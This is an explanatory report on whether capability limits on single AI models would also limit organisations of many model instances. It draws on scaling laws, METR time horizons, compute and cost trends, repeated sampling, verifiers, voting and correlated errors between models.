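# Do limits on single AI models limit what organisations of AI models can do?

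## What a limit on a single model is, and what an organisation of models is

Large language models are AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text. Companies have improved them mostly by scaling, which means training bigger models on more data with more computing power ("compute"). Each round of scaling costs far more than the one before, and the gains might one day stop. Suppose they stop when a model is as capable as a good human researcher, and a company then runs a million copies of that model. No single copy can do what a good researcher could not. But we cannot infer that the million together have the same limit, just as we cannot infer what a large laboratory can build from the talent of its average employee.

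In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) consider it unlikely that AI would level off near human intelligence if one counts collectives of AI systems as well as single ones. But in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) doubts that large numbers of agents working in parallel will raise capabilities dramatically.

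A *model* is a trained AI system with fixed weights, which are the numbers set during training. An *instance* is one running copy of a model, and a model can have many instances at once. An *agent* is an instance that pursues a goal over many steps with tools, such as a web browser or a code editor. An *AI organisation* is a set of agents that divide, coordinate and combine work towards a common result. A million people who each chat with their own instance do not make up an AI organisation, because nobody combines the results. An AI organisation could be designed, as a fully automated company would be, or it could grow out of a market in which agents buy and sell services, and Genewein and colleagues discuss both.

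### Scaling laws

Developers expected scaling to work because of *scaling laws*, regularities that researchers found by training models of many sizes and measuring their errors. The general form is

loss = floor + constant × compute^(−α)

The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next word in unseen text. The floor is the part of the loss that no model could remove, because what people write is not completely predictable. The exponent α determines how quickly the rest of the loss falls as compute grows, and it is small, so the loss falls slowly.

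Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University, calculates how much compute it takes to halve a model's loss in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay published by Forethought. In the scaling law that OpenAI reported in 2020, the exponent for compute, α, was 0.05, and the fit had no floor on the loss. Halving the loss therefore means multiplying compute by 2^(1/0.05), or 2^20, which is about a million. On OpenAI's graph, the loss does fall from 6 to 3 as compute rises by a factor of a million. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord adds that the next halving would take another millionfold increase in compute, and that the one after that is probably out of reach.

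The factor of a million applies only to that fit. A later law, which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, does include a floor, and the part of the loss above it shrinks faster, halving with roughly every ninetyfold increase in compute if the developer splits the compute well between model size and data. But the total loss levels off towards the floor, so it improves more and more slowly even on a logarithmic scale, which Ord counts as even worse scaling. On either fit, each time a developer multiplies compute by the same factor, the loss falls by less than it did the time before.

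Better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year, according to estimates in the Forethought essay. This shrinks the constant in the formula but leaves the exponent unchanged.

The other half of Ord's paradox is that a small drop in loss can come with a clear gain in capability. GPT-3 took about 70 times the compute of GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times that of GPT-3. With an exponent of 0.05, a 70-fold increase lowers the loss by only about a fifth. Yet users and the people who paid for the models found each one plainly better than the last. Nobody has a formula for predicting what a model can do from its loss, so a nearly flat loss curve is weak evidence that capability is about to flatten too.

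### Three kinds of individual limit

An *individual limit* is a point past which scaling up a single model adds little or no capability, or costs more than anyone will pay. At least three situations fit that description, and they affect an organisation of models quite differently.

The mildest limit is steeply rising cost. Models keep improving, but each step takes such a large multiple of the previous budget that at some point nobody will pay for the next one. That point depends on revenue. Ord told 80,000 Hours that the investment driving scaling could dry up if ten times the training compute brings in only five times the money. He thinks something like this happened with GPT-4.5, which used about ten times the compute of GPT-4. OpenAI announced it quietly and soon moved to retire it, though Ord grants that others dispute his interpretation.

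The companies then began to spend more compute on *inference*, the running of a finished model, so that it could work longer on each question. A company pays for training once and can spread the cost over every later use, but it pays for extra inference each time. By Ord's rule of thumb, replacing a tenfold increase in training with inference makes every use ten times as expensive. A system that might have cost a dollar an hour could therefore cost $10,000 an hour if inference had to replace the increase in training across two GPT generations. An AI organisation's extra agents also use inference, so it has to pay for the gains they bring again with each task.

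A true ceiling would be a point past which no amount of compute would make a model of this type more capable. The floor in the scaling law is not evidence of one, because a model that reached the floor would predict text as well as anything could, and nobody knows how capable such a model would be. Genewein and colleagues' list of possible bottlenecks includes better candidates. Large neural networks trained in the present way may be insufficient for human-level AI, or systems that learn from human concepts may be unable to form new ones.

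Other limits come from outside the model, in the supply of money, data or energy. These inputs may run out while further scaling is still worthwhile. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that the supply of high-quality text will be exhausted later this decade, and they list investment, chips, power and sites for data centres among the other things that would have to keep growing. They also give reasons why the data shortage may turn out to be only a nuisance. Developers can train models on simulations, or let a model use extra compute to improve its own answers and then train the next model on the results.

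The options open to the company with its million researchers depend on which of these limits it has met. If it is short of training text, it can still run more copies, because a finished model needs no new text to run. It can't do so if it is short of chips or electricity, which every copy needs. If the limit is rising cost, the company can decline to pay seventy times as much for the next model and spend part of the money on more copies of the present one. If the limit is a true ceiling, the company can only run more copies or organise them better, unless it finds a new kind of model.

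### No stop as of late 2026

All of this is conditional. Models have not stopped improving, and the most-watched measure of their progress has been speeding up.

That measure is the *time horizon*, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that an agent can complete with a given probability. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it, an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. METR also reports an 80% horizon. The paper that introduced the measure, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and had reached about 110 minutes with OpenAI's o3. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment,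 Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months by November 2026. At that time, public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

The trend is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous author, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and for failed human attempts, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual variation between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Some doublings are also harder to achieve than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted the data and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for an AI, while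 difficulty climbs steadily beyond 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The stronger complaint is that benchmark tasks are too tidy. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google have released on work inside the two companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times longer than OpenAI's real one and 41 times longer than Google's. This gap is serious, and it is a reason not to read "27 hours" as "a day of any researcher's job". But it concerns how good models are at messy work and doesn't suggest that they have stopped improving at it. OpenAI's internal horizon grew between June and October 2026, though much more slowly than forecast.

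Evidence from inside another company supports the same conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that capabilities there were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Mowshowitz also reports that METR observed no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would keep progress from accelerating further. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

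Progress has also had more than one source, which makes a sudden halt less likely. The writer Benjamin Todd predicted in 2025 that four drivers would keep working through 2028: the initial training on text, reinforcement learning (training by reward for success), extra compute at the time of use, and scaffolding, the software that turns a model into an agent. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that all four have done so. The last two act outside the model's weights, so a model's time horizon already depends partly on the software and compute around it.

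### What an organisation can be better at

The *aggregate capability* of an AI organisation is what it can do as a whole. It has four measures: how fast the organisation finishes a piece of work, how much work it completes, how reliable the results are, and how hard a task it can complete. A limit on a single model can constrain one of these while barely affecting another.

A ceiling on a model's ability does not stop an organisation from getting through more work by adding instances. A million researcher-level instances can read and summarise a million papers in the time one of them needs for one paper. Many agents also finish sooner than one if the work splits into parts, but if every step needs the result of the last, they can go no faster than a single instance. An organisation can be more reliable than its members if some agents check what others produce, as far as the checkers can tell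 a right answer from a wrong one.

The opening question matters most for the hardest task. If the million agents can break a problem into pieces that a good researcher could handle, the group may solve something that no member could have solved in a lifetime. But adding members may not help if the problem requires a single idea that is beyond every member.

OpenAI's o3 solved around 80% of a set of visual puzzles, compared with around 20% for its predecessor, o1, but it used about a thousand times as much compute per puzzle. As discussed on 80,000 Hours, OpenAI's chart is consistent with o3 being no more efficient than o1, so most or all of the fourfold increase in success rate may have come from using more compute on each attempt. For one such puzzle, which Ord's ten-year-old could do in a couple of minutes, o3 wrote about as much text as there is in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*.

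METR's November tests show the opposite pattern, a weakness that persists while other abilities improve quickly. The time horizon on coding tasks kept doubling. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, which it can't do for either of these tasks. A company could have a million copies of a model write a million such evaluations by tomorrow, but they would do it little good unless some were useful and somebody could identify them.

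"The level of a good human researcher" is an idealisation, because real models are far above that level at some parts of research and below it at others. Their progress could also stop in one part years before it stops in another.

### Superintelligence is a level, runaway improvement a rate

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three kinds of superintelligence, which correspond fairly well to the measures above. A *speed* superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A *collective* superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing mind or group across many very general fields. A *quality* superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. The company with its million researchers is clearly aiming for the collective kind, with some added speed.

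Bostrom doubted that quantity can always replace quality, and asked whether an office building full of hack writers could write a novel as good as Proust's. He also argued that the three forms of superintelligence have the same *indirect* reach, since any one of them could in time develop the technology to create the others. That argument fails if the individual limit applies to every kind of machine anyone could build, because a collective superintelligence could then never create a quality superintelligence. If the limit applies only to today's kind of model, the collective might get past it by inventing another kind.

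Genewein and colleagues give definitions that are more useful for judging whether an organisation has reached a given level of capability, because they set a standard that can be applied to a group. They define *artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, as a system that performs at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. *Artificial superintelligence*, or ASI, must outperform large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. As an example, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. An ASI reliably beats such a group, and takes perhaps a tenth of the time or less. They specify 2010 because people with today's technology might spend the ten years building an ASI and then give it the problem. A system that performs at expert level on all tasks, but not above it, falls between the two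 definitions.

Genewein and colleagues say explicitly that an ASI may be a collective of millions of instances, and they set this bar high partly to avoid drawing a line between individuals and collectives. Thirty thousand experts working for ten years put in 300,000 years of labour, and a million instances working at human pace put in as much in under four months. The company in the opening case therefore has enough hours, but it is still an open question whether the work of a million copies adds up the way their hours do.

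Superintelligence is a level of ability above that of large groups of human experts on almost all tasks, regardless of how or how quickly a system reached it. It is often mentioned alongside runaway self-improvement and is easy to confuse with it. Runaway self-improvement is a process in which AI does the research that improves AI, and the rate of progress keeps rising.

Steady growth can add up to a very large increase without any runaway. Genewein and colleagues estimate that *effective compute*, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of ten billion in ten years. A runaway could also start and then die down well short of superintelligence.

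The same evidence can also change a forecast of when AI will automate AI research more than a forecast of how fast progress will be afterwards. After METR's assessment of Anthropic, Tom Davidson, who models the feedback from AI to AI research, became much more confident that AI would soon fully automate that research. But he only moderately revised his estimate of the chance that progress would then keep accelerating, because the compute needed for experiments could still become the bottleneck (Davidson 2026, *Updates from METR report*).

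## Running more copies of the same model, and running them faster

The simplest way to get more out of a model that has stopped improving is to run more of it. The number of instances a company can run at once comes from a division:

instances = computing power available for running the model ÷ computing power that one instance needs

Suppose a company has 24,000 chips, each chip can generate 2,000 tokens (word fragments) a second, and each instance of the model works at 40 tokens a second. Each chip can then run 50 instances, so the company can run 1.2 million. But a chip may run out of memory before it reaches 50 instances. Its instances share one copy of the model's weights, but each needs its own memory for the text it is working on, and an agent on a long task accumulates a lot of text.

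### From compute to headcount

Genewein and colleagues multiply three trends to get their figure of tenfold yearly growth in effective compute. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on hardware, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for the same performance to about a third. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10 to be conservative.

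An earlier version of their paper applied this rate to models that reach human level and then stop improving. If a company could run only 1,000 instances at first, it could run 10,000 after a year and 100 million after five, or 1 million at a hundred times the speed. The November 2026 version replaces this example with a scenario called Cognitive Industrialization, in which the best models stall but today's abilities become cheap and widely available, and companies build large standardised infrastructure for automated mental work. This scenario does not include an estimate of how many instances a company could run.

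The paper still gives the growth rates behind the old example, and the result depends heavily on hardware spending. If companies spent the same amount on hardware every year, the factor of 2.5 from rising spending would disappear, and effective compute would grow about fourfold a year. A thousand instances would then become about a million in five years, a hundredth of the original figure.

| What keeps growing | Growth per year | Instances after five years, from 1,000 | Time to reach 100 million |
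|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware, spending and algorithms | 10× | 100 million | 5 years |
| Hardware and algorithms, flat spending | 4× | 1 million | 8 years |
| Algorithms only | 3× | 240,000 | 10 years |
| Hardware only, flat spending | 1.5× | 7,600 | 28 years |

The second row is probably the better guide to a world where single models have hit a limit. Much of the money now going into chips is spent in the expectation of better models. Investors who stopped expecting them would have less reason to raise their spending every year, though they might still raise it if existing models earned enough.

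Nothing of the kind had happened by late 2026. According to *Our latest work*, Epoch AI's running list of its research findings, Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year in November and OpenAI's threefold. The list also shows that the world's capacity for running agents, which is closer to what an AI organisation needs, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. Epoch AI bases the larger figure on an index that includes memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic.

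The factor of 3 for algorithms is the least certain of the three factors. Researchers measured it largely by the compute needed to train a model to a given standard, but the number of instances depends on the compute needed to run each one. The two often fall together because a smaller model needs less compute for both, but they don't have to. Estimates also vary a good deal. Genewein and colleagues cite one of 6× a year for algorithms alone, and a rough calculation by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse in which the whole AI "population" grows about 25-fold a year. At that rate, a thousand instances would become nearly ten billion in five years.

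### Copies and speed are different resources

A hundred million instances at ordinary speed produce as much text per day as one million at a hundred times that speed, but the two workforces aren't interchangeable. Either could do in about a day the 300,000 years of labour that the experts in the earlier test for superintelligence supply over ten years.

Some of those ten years, though, may be spent on steps that each depend on the one before. If these steps alone would take a person ten years, a hundred million ordinary-speed instances would also need ten years, with most of them idle, while a million fast ones would need about five weeks. A superintelligence must also be faster than the experts, so extra copies can't meet the standard on a problem like this without extra speed.

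Making each instance faster is harder than running more instances. A chip does the most work when it serves many instances at once, so a company that wants each instance to run very fast gets less total work out of the same hardware. The model also has to produce its words one after another, which limits how much spreading an instance over more chips can speed it up. Even an instance that thinks a hundred times faster still has to wait for a slow experiment to finish.

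### The argument from numbers

Although the headcount example has gone, Genewein and colleagues still argue that numbers might be enough. Set out in steps, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Developers build a model that works at human level across most mental tasks.
2. Effective compute goes on growing, even if the model never gets any better.
3. Developers can therefore run millions or billions of instances, each much faster than a person.
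4. So many fast human-level instances, working together, would outperform large groups of human experts on almost every task.
5. A system that does this is superintelligent, whether it is one machine or many.

If all of this is true, a superintelligence could exist even if none of its members were smarter than a person. The first two steps are forecasts, the third mostly follows from them, and the fifth is a definition. The argument depends almost entirely on the fourth step, that greater numbers produce greater ability.

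Genewein and colleagues give this step less support than the others. They write that it "seems hard to argue" that such a workforce would not be the jump to superintelligence, which appeals to the reader's intuition. Elsewhere they are more careful, and list which kinds of tasks groups can do better than their members as an open question. They conclude that large enough groups would probably be superhuman "at least in a quantitative sense". An organisation that does an enormous amount of ordinary work could fit that description without meeting their own definition of superintelligence.

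The argument also has a gap between its first and fourth steps. Their human-level AI only matches a *median* person, and a million people of median ability in mathematics would not obviously outperform a good mathematics department. The company imagined at the start of this report is better placed, because its model is already as capable as a good researcher. Genewein and colleagues would reply that the first human-level AI will already be superhuman at many things, since today's models are, but we can't infer from this how good it will be at the tasks where it is only average.

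Genewein and colleagues point out that simply giving a brute-force search more compute fails in nearly every realistic domain, including chess. A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves, so a program that tries every line can look only about four moves further ahead (counting each player's move separately) with a million times as much compute. Strong chess programs play well because they are better at choosing which lines to ignore. If a research problem resembles this kind of search, a million more instances of the same quality would help a little, and a small improvement in judgement could help more. It is a separate question whether any number of instances can supply an insight that all of them lack.

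### What digital workers can do that human staff cannot

The fourth step is more plausible for AI than for people, because an AI workforce has several advantages that no employer can get from human workers. None of these advantages requires a more intelligent model, so they would remain even if individual models reached a limit on their intelligence.

The most important difference between AI models and human workers is that models can be copied exactly. A company that wants another experienced chemist has to hire one or spend years training one. Once it has a model that can do the job, it can copy the file. It can copy the agent's memory too, so one agent that has spent a week learning its way around a large piece of software can become a thousand agents that all know it equally well. The copies also inherit the original's mistakes, which matters a great deal when they are supposed to check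 one another.

A company can also pause its digital workers, save them and restart them later, so it can run a huge staff for one afternoon without hiring or firing anybody. Genewein and colleagues think that a developer could expand its workforce of AI researchers about twentyfold within hours by moving chips from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. Training that many more human researchers takes years.

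Copies of a model can also learn from each other's experience, so a lesson that one agent learns could in principle reach a million agents. Developers can store what one instance saw and did, and train the others on it. If the instances are identical, developers can also average the weight changes computed from each one's experience, which is how they already spread the training of a single model over thousands of chips.

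In practice, copies often share a lesson as a written note, because most models' weights don't change between training runs. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that watching somebody else's experience isn't always enough to learn how to act.

Models take in and produce information very quickly. They can read several books in seconds, and an AI chief executive could more or less talk to every employee, which would reduce the need for layers of managers. But combining a million employees' reports into a coherent picture would still take tokens and time.

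Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, sees a disadvantage in this bandwidth. He argues that people have to build deep, compact models of the world and of each other because they communicate slowly, while a machine that can exchange everything may never need to. Genewein and colleagues respond that models trained on human writing seem to pick up human abstractions to some extent, though they aren't sure this is enough.

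### Better answers can mean fewer workers

The compute needed per instance has only fallen so far. But developers now get much of their progress by making models use more compute on each task, which reduces the number of copies a given amount of compute can run. If the effective compute the best agents need for an hour's work grew tenfold each year, matching the yearly growth in effective compute available, the number of frontier-level workers would not rise.

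Ord (2025) investigates whether something like this is happening in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* He notes that between GPT-2 and the models of 2025, the number of weights in a model grew about 4,000-fold and the number of tokens it generates per task grew about 100,000-fold. Efficiency gains offset part of this growth, so he looks for the actual cost in dollars.

He calculates an hourly wage for an agent by dividing the cost of running it on a task by the hours a human expert would need for the same task. The data come from a METR chart that shows how long a task each model can complete at different levels of spending. At first, task length grows faster than spending. The hourly cost is lowest at a *sweet spot*, after which returns diminish until the curve is nearly flat.

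At the task lengths where they were most cost-effective, the models ranged from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for o3, compared with about $120 for a human software engineer on the same chart. The hourly cost climbs steeply as tasks get longer. Grok 4 rose from 40 cents to $13 an hour at the point where its curve flattened out. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, or roughly $10 and $240 per task. On 90-minute tasks, the limit of its abilities, o3 cost $350 an hour and failed half the time.

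A company with $1 million to spend on each hour of work could hire about 8,300 human engineers. The same money would buy the equivalent of 2.5 million engineers from Grok 4 on tasks where it is most cost-effective, but only about 77,000 on tasks near the limit of its abilities. With o3 at its limit, the company would get the equivalent of fewer than 3,000, so hiring humans would give it a larger workforce.

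These figures are uncertain. Ord suspects that the prices for OpenAI's models were several times too high, because METR had estimated them from the prices of an older model. His sample is small, and all the models in it are more than a year old. He describes the link between longer tasks and higher hourly costs as weak but clear. The rise in cost *within* each curve is much more reliable, because an error in a model's price would move the whole curve without changing its shape.

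Developers have some reason to hold costs down, because a very large model makes every token expensive, so the same budget covers less thinking per task. Genewein and colleagues expect that this may slow the growth in model size.

### Frontier tasks get dearer while fixed tasks get cheaper

Epoch AI's work on prices appears to contradict all this. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. It tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess over three years. In January 2025, o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

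Other estimates also show prices falling, but at widely different rates. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that put the yearly fall at between 10-fold and 1,000-fold, depending on the level of performance. It also cites a study that found a fall of about 24-fold on one mathematics benchmark but only about threefold on a different benchmark. Even within Epoch AI's data, prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics and 7- to 10-fold on games.

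The two findings are compatible because they hold different things fixed. Roodman and Bye track the price of a fixed level of performance over time. Ord takes models from about the same period and examines how the price changes as tasks get harder. Ben Cottier of Epoch AI describes both trends in a talk, *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*. Reasoning models do better the more one spends on running them, but any given level of performance quickly gets cheaper. Each new ability is therefore expensive at first, and its price falls while developers are already paying a high price for the next one.

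If o3's $350 an hour fell at Epoch AI's average rate of 13-fold a year, it would be about $27 after one year and $2 after two. The million-dollar budget that bought fewer than 3,000 workers would then buy about 37,000 after one year and almost half a million after two. This is only an illustration, because *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) bases that rate on maths, science and game benchmarks, none of which is much like a long software engineering task.

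Price data can mislead as a guide to how many AI workers a company can afford, because the cheap system is usually a different model. GPT-5.6 Luna matched o3's score on one science test, but it may not be able to replace o3 in every job. A company that replaces o3 with Luna may get a workforce that is larger but weaker in ways the test doesn't measure.

The price of a given level of performance falls about 75-fold a year when a model first reaches that level, but 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may charge a premium until competitors catch up. A developer running its own model doesn't pay this premium, so the early price drop would overstate how many more instances it could afford.

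As long as models keep improving, a company has to choose between a few of the newest agents and many more slightly older ones. If individual models reached a limit, the best available level of capability would stop rising, and its price would start to fall as the prices of lower levels already do. At the slower rate of 4.7-fold a year, close to the fourfold growth in the flat-spending case, a workforce of 1,000 would pass two million in five years.

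## Many attempts at one problem, and choosing the right answer

A company can give all its extra instances the same problem and keep the best answer. This takes the least organisation of any way to use them, since nobody has to divide up the work and the instances don't need to communicate. It is also the easiest to analyse, because a short formula gives the most that extra attempts can achieve.

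### Coverage

Suppose a model has a probability p of solving a problem in one attempt, and the attempts are independent. It fails once with probability 1 − p, and k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. *Coverage*, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, is therefore

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 0.001, one attempt will almost certainly fail, but coverage is 63% with 1,000 attempts and over 99% with 5,000. In general, k attempts give good odds on a problem the model solves about once in k tries. A company running a million instances would have a 63% chance of getting at least one correct answer to a problem its model solves once in a million attempts. But if p is 0, coverage is 0 however large k is, so the single model's limit applies fully to the group.

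Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured how coverage grows over as many as 10,000 attempts per problem. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of a set of programming-contest problems with one attempt each and 7.1% with 10,000. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of a set of real software issues with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43% with one attempt each. Repetition could also be cheaper. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model cost $10.80 in total and fixed 29.6% of the issues, while one attempt per issue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $51 and fixed 26.7%.

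The same experiments include a case where p was zero or close to it. None of the eight models in the Pythia family solved any of the programming-contest problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training data contained too little code. On mathematics problems, one of the smallest Pythia models solved 0.27% with one attempt at each and 57% with 10,000.

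A stronger model can meet the same barrier on harder problems. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (October 2025), GPT-5 was given 100 more attempts at each of ten very hard mathematics problems that it had failed to solve in 32 runs. It solved none of them. This doesn't prove that p was zero. If GPT-5 had a one-in-a-thousand chance of success on each attempt, there would still be a 37% chance that all 1,000 new attempts failed. It takes a great many attempts to distinguish a problem the model can't solve from one it is very unlikely to solve.

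Coverage of a whole set of problems also rises more slowly than the formula predicts for a problem of average difficulty, because the easy problems are solved first and the hard ones remain. Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *When More Sampling Hurts* that, under a common model of how difficulty varies, the share of problems unsolved after k attempts shrinks in proportion to k^(−α), where α is small if many of the problems are very hard. Halving that share takes four times as many attempts when α = 0.5 and sixteen times as many when α = 0.25. *MOOSE-Star* (2026) describes the same levelling-off when a model generates scientific hypotheses by brute force.

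Rewarding a model for correct answers during training may raise its success rate on the first attempt but shrink the set of problems it can solve in 256 attempts. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) investigates this pattern. The model that performs best alone is therefore not always the best choice when many copies attempt the same problem.

### Checkers that let wrong answers through

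Coverage counts a problem as solved if at least one attempt is correct. But a company with 5,000 answers, of which perhaps five are right, has gained nothing until it can find one of the five. To do that, it needs a *verifier*, which is whatever distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones.

The best verifiers are proof checkers. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, the checker rejects a proof if any step is faulty. A company can keep making attempts until one passes, and its success rate then equals its coverage. Somebody still has to check that the formal statement means what the mathematicians intended.

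Most other verifiers sometimes accept a wrong answer. Suppose a set of software tests passes every correct program, but also 1% of the wrong ones. If a model writes a correct program once in a thousand attempts, 100,000 attempts produce 100 correct programs, which all pass, and 99,900 wrong ones, of which 999 pass. Only 9% of the programs that pass are correct. More attempts don't raise this share, because they add correct and incorrect passes in the same proportion. If the model were right half the time, 99% of the programs that pass the same tests would be correct.

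Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found this effect in real models in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (first circulated as *Inference Scaling fLaws*). They collected programs that passed the standard tests of two coding benchmarks, then ran much more thorough tests on them. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong. For several weak models, no number of attempts would have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, because their passing programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempt.

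Stroebl and colleagues also assigned a penalty to each wrong program that passed. The best number of attempts was then often below ten, even when attempts were free, because the problems that take many attempts are the hard ones, where a program that passes is most likely to be wrong. If a wrong program does more harm than a correct one does good, it can be best not to use a weak model at all.

Tests can also reject correct answers. Brown and colleagues found that the tests for 35 of 122 programming-contest problems rejected at least one solution that the benchmark listed as correct. For a company with cheap instances, this is usually a smaller problem than accepting wrong answers, because it can keep trying until a correct answer passes.

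*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) proves that a verifier for finished answers can be useless for choosing between half-finished ones. This matters for long tasks where agents need to catch errors at each step.

### Voting

Without a verifier, a company can let its instances vote. The classic argument for voting is a theorem about majorities that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes it for a choice between two options, such as guilty or innocent. If each voter is more likely than not to be right, and the voters are independent, a larger group is more likely to choose correctly by majority vote, and the probability approaches certainty as the group grows.

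Voting makes a group more reliable than its members on questions they tend to get right, and less reliable on questions they tend to get wrong. With 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each voter is right 40% of the time, that falls to about 2%.

The philosopher Franz Dietrich (2008) argues that no single way of understanding the probabilities justifies both of Condorcet's assumptions. Copies of a model illustrate the difficulty. On any one question, their attempts are close to independent, but on some questions the model is more likely to be wrong than right. Averaged over many questions, the model may be right more often than not, but its copies are then far from independent, because the same questions are hard for all of them. Bay and Yearick measured the correlation between attempts by a small Llama model and found it was about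 0.0007 with the problem held fixed, and 0.4 across the whole set of problems.

When a question has many possible answers, the right one can win with well under half the votes if the wrong votes are spread across many answers. The Llama model made 256 attempts at each of 500 mathematics problems. A single attempt was right about 27% of the time, while the most common answer was right for 45% of the problems. Voting reached that accuracy after about 64 attempts and barely improved with more, even though 88% of the problems had a correct answer somewhere among the 256. Bay and Yearick explain that adding votes only makes it more certain that the answer the model gives most often will win, even when that answer is wrong.

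Scoring the answers with another model often has the same problem. Brown and colleagues tried majority voting, a *reward model* (a model trained to score answers) and a combination of the two on a set of mathematics problems. Increasing the number of attempts from 100 to 10,000 raised coverage from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the accuracy of the best method rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) reports a similar gap with a verifier trained for the task. On its harder problems, coverage rose from 60% to 69% when attempts increased from 8 to 16, while the accuracy of the chosen answers stayed at 38%.

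### Why different models make the same mistakes

If copies of one model share its blind spots, a company could poll several different models instead. People get a similar benefit from consulting others. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reviews research which found that averaging the estimates of several people helps more than averaging repeated estimates from one person. How much a company gains by mixing models depends on how often they get the same questions wrong.

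Statisticians measure this with a correlation, ρ. It is 0 if one agent's being wrong tells us nothing about whether another is wrong, and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. Correlation makes the average of n agents' results less reliable than the average of n independent ones. Its variance (the usual measure of random error) is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ. The *effective team size*, the number of independent agents that would supply as much evidence, is therefore

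effective team size = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For 1,000 agents with ρ = 0.1, the effective size is 1,000 / 100.9, or about 10. A million agents would also count as about 10, because the effective size cannot exceed 1/ρ. The formula applies to averages and, roughly, to votes. Correlation also makes coverage rise more slowly, but the formula does not cap coverage, because a company with a perfect verifier needs only one success.

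Correlations between real models' errors are well above 0.1. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The answer that most of 100 people had chosen counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of questions and the best single model on 71.8%. If the models had found the same questions hard but otherwise made their mistakes independently, the majority would have been right on about 94%.

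On two other sets of questions, the best single model beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points. A company could use that model instead of the panel only if it knew which model was best, and it would need some questions with known answers to find out. Even when all nine models agreed, as they did on 319 questions in the first set, they were wrong 9% of the time.

Using models from different companies did little to make their errors less alike. In Kohli's panel, the three pairs with the most similar errors each combined models from two companies, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering made their errors slightly more alike.

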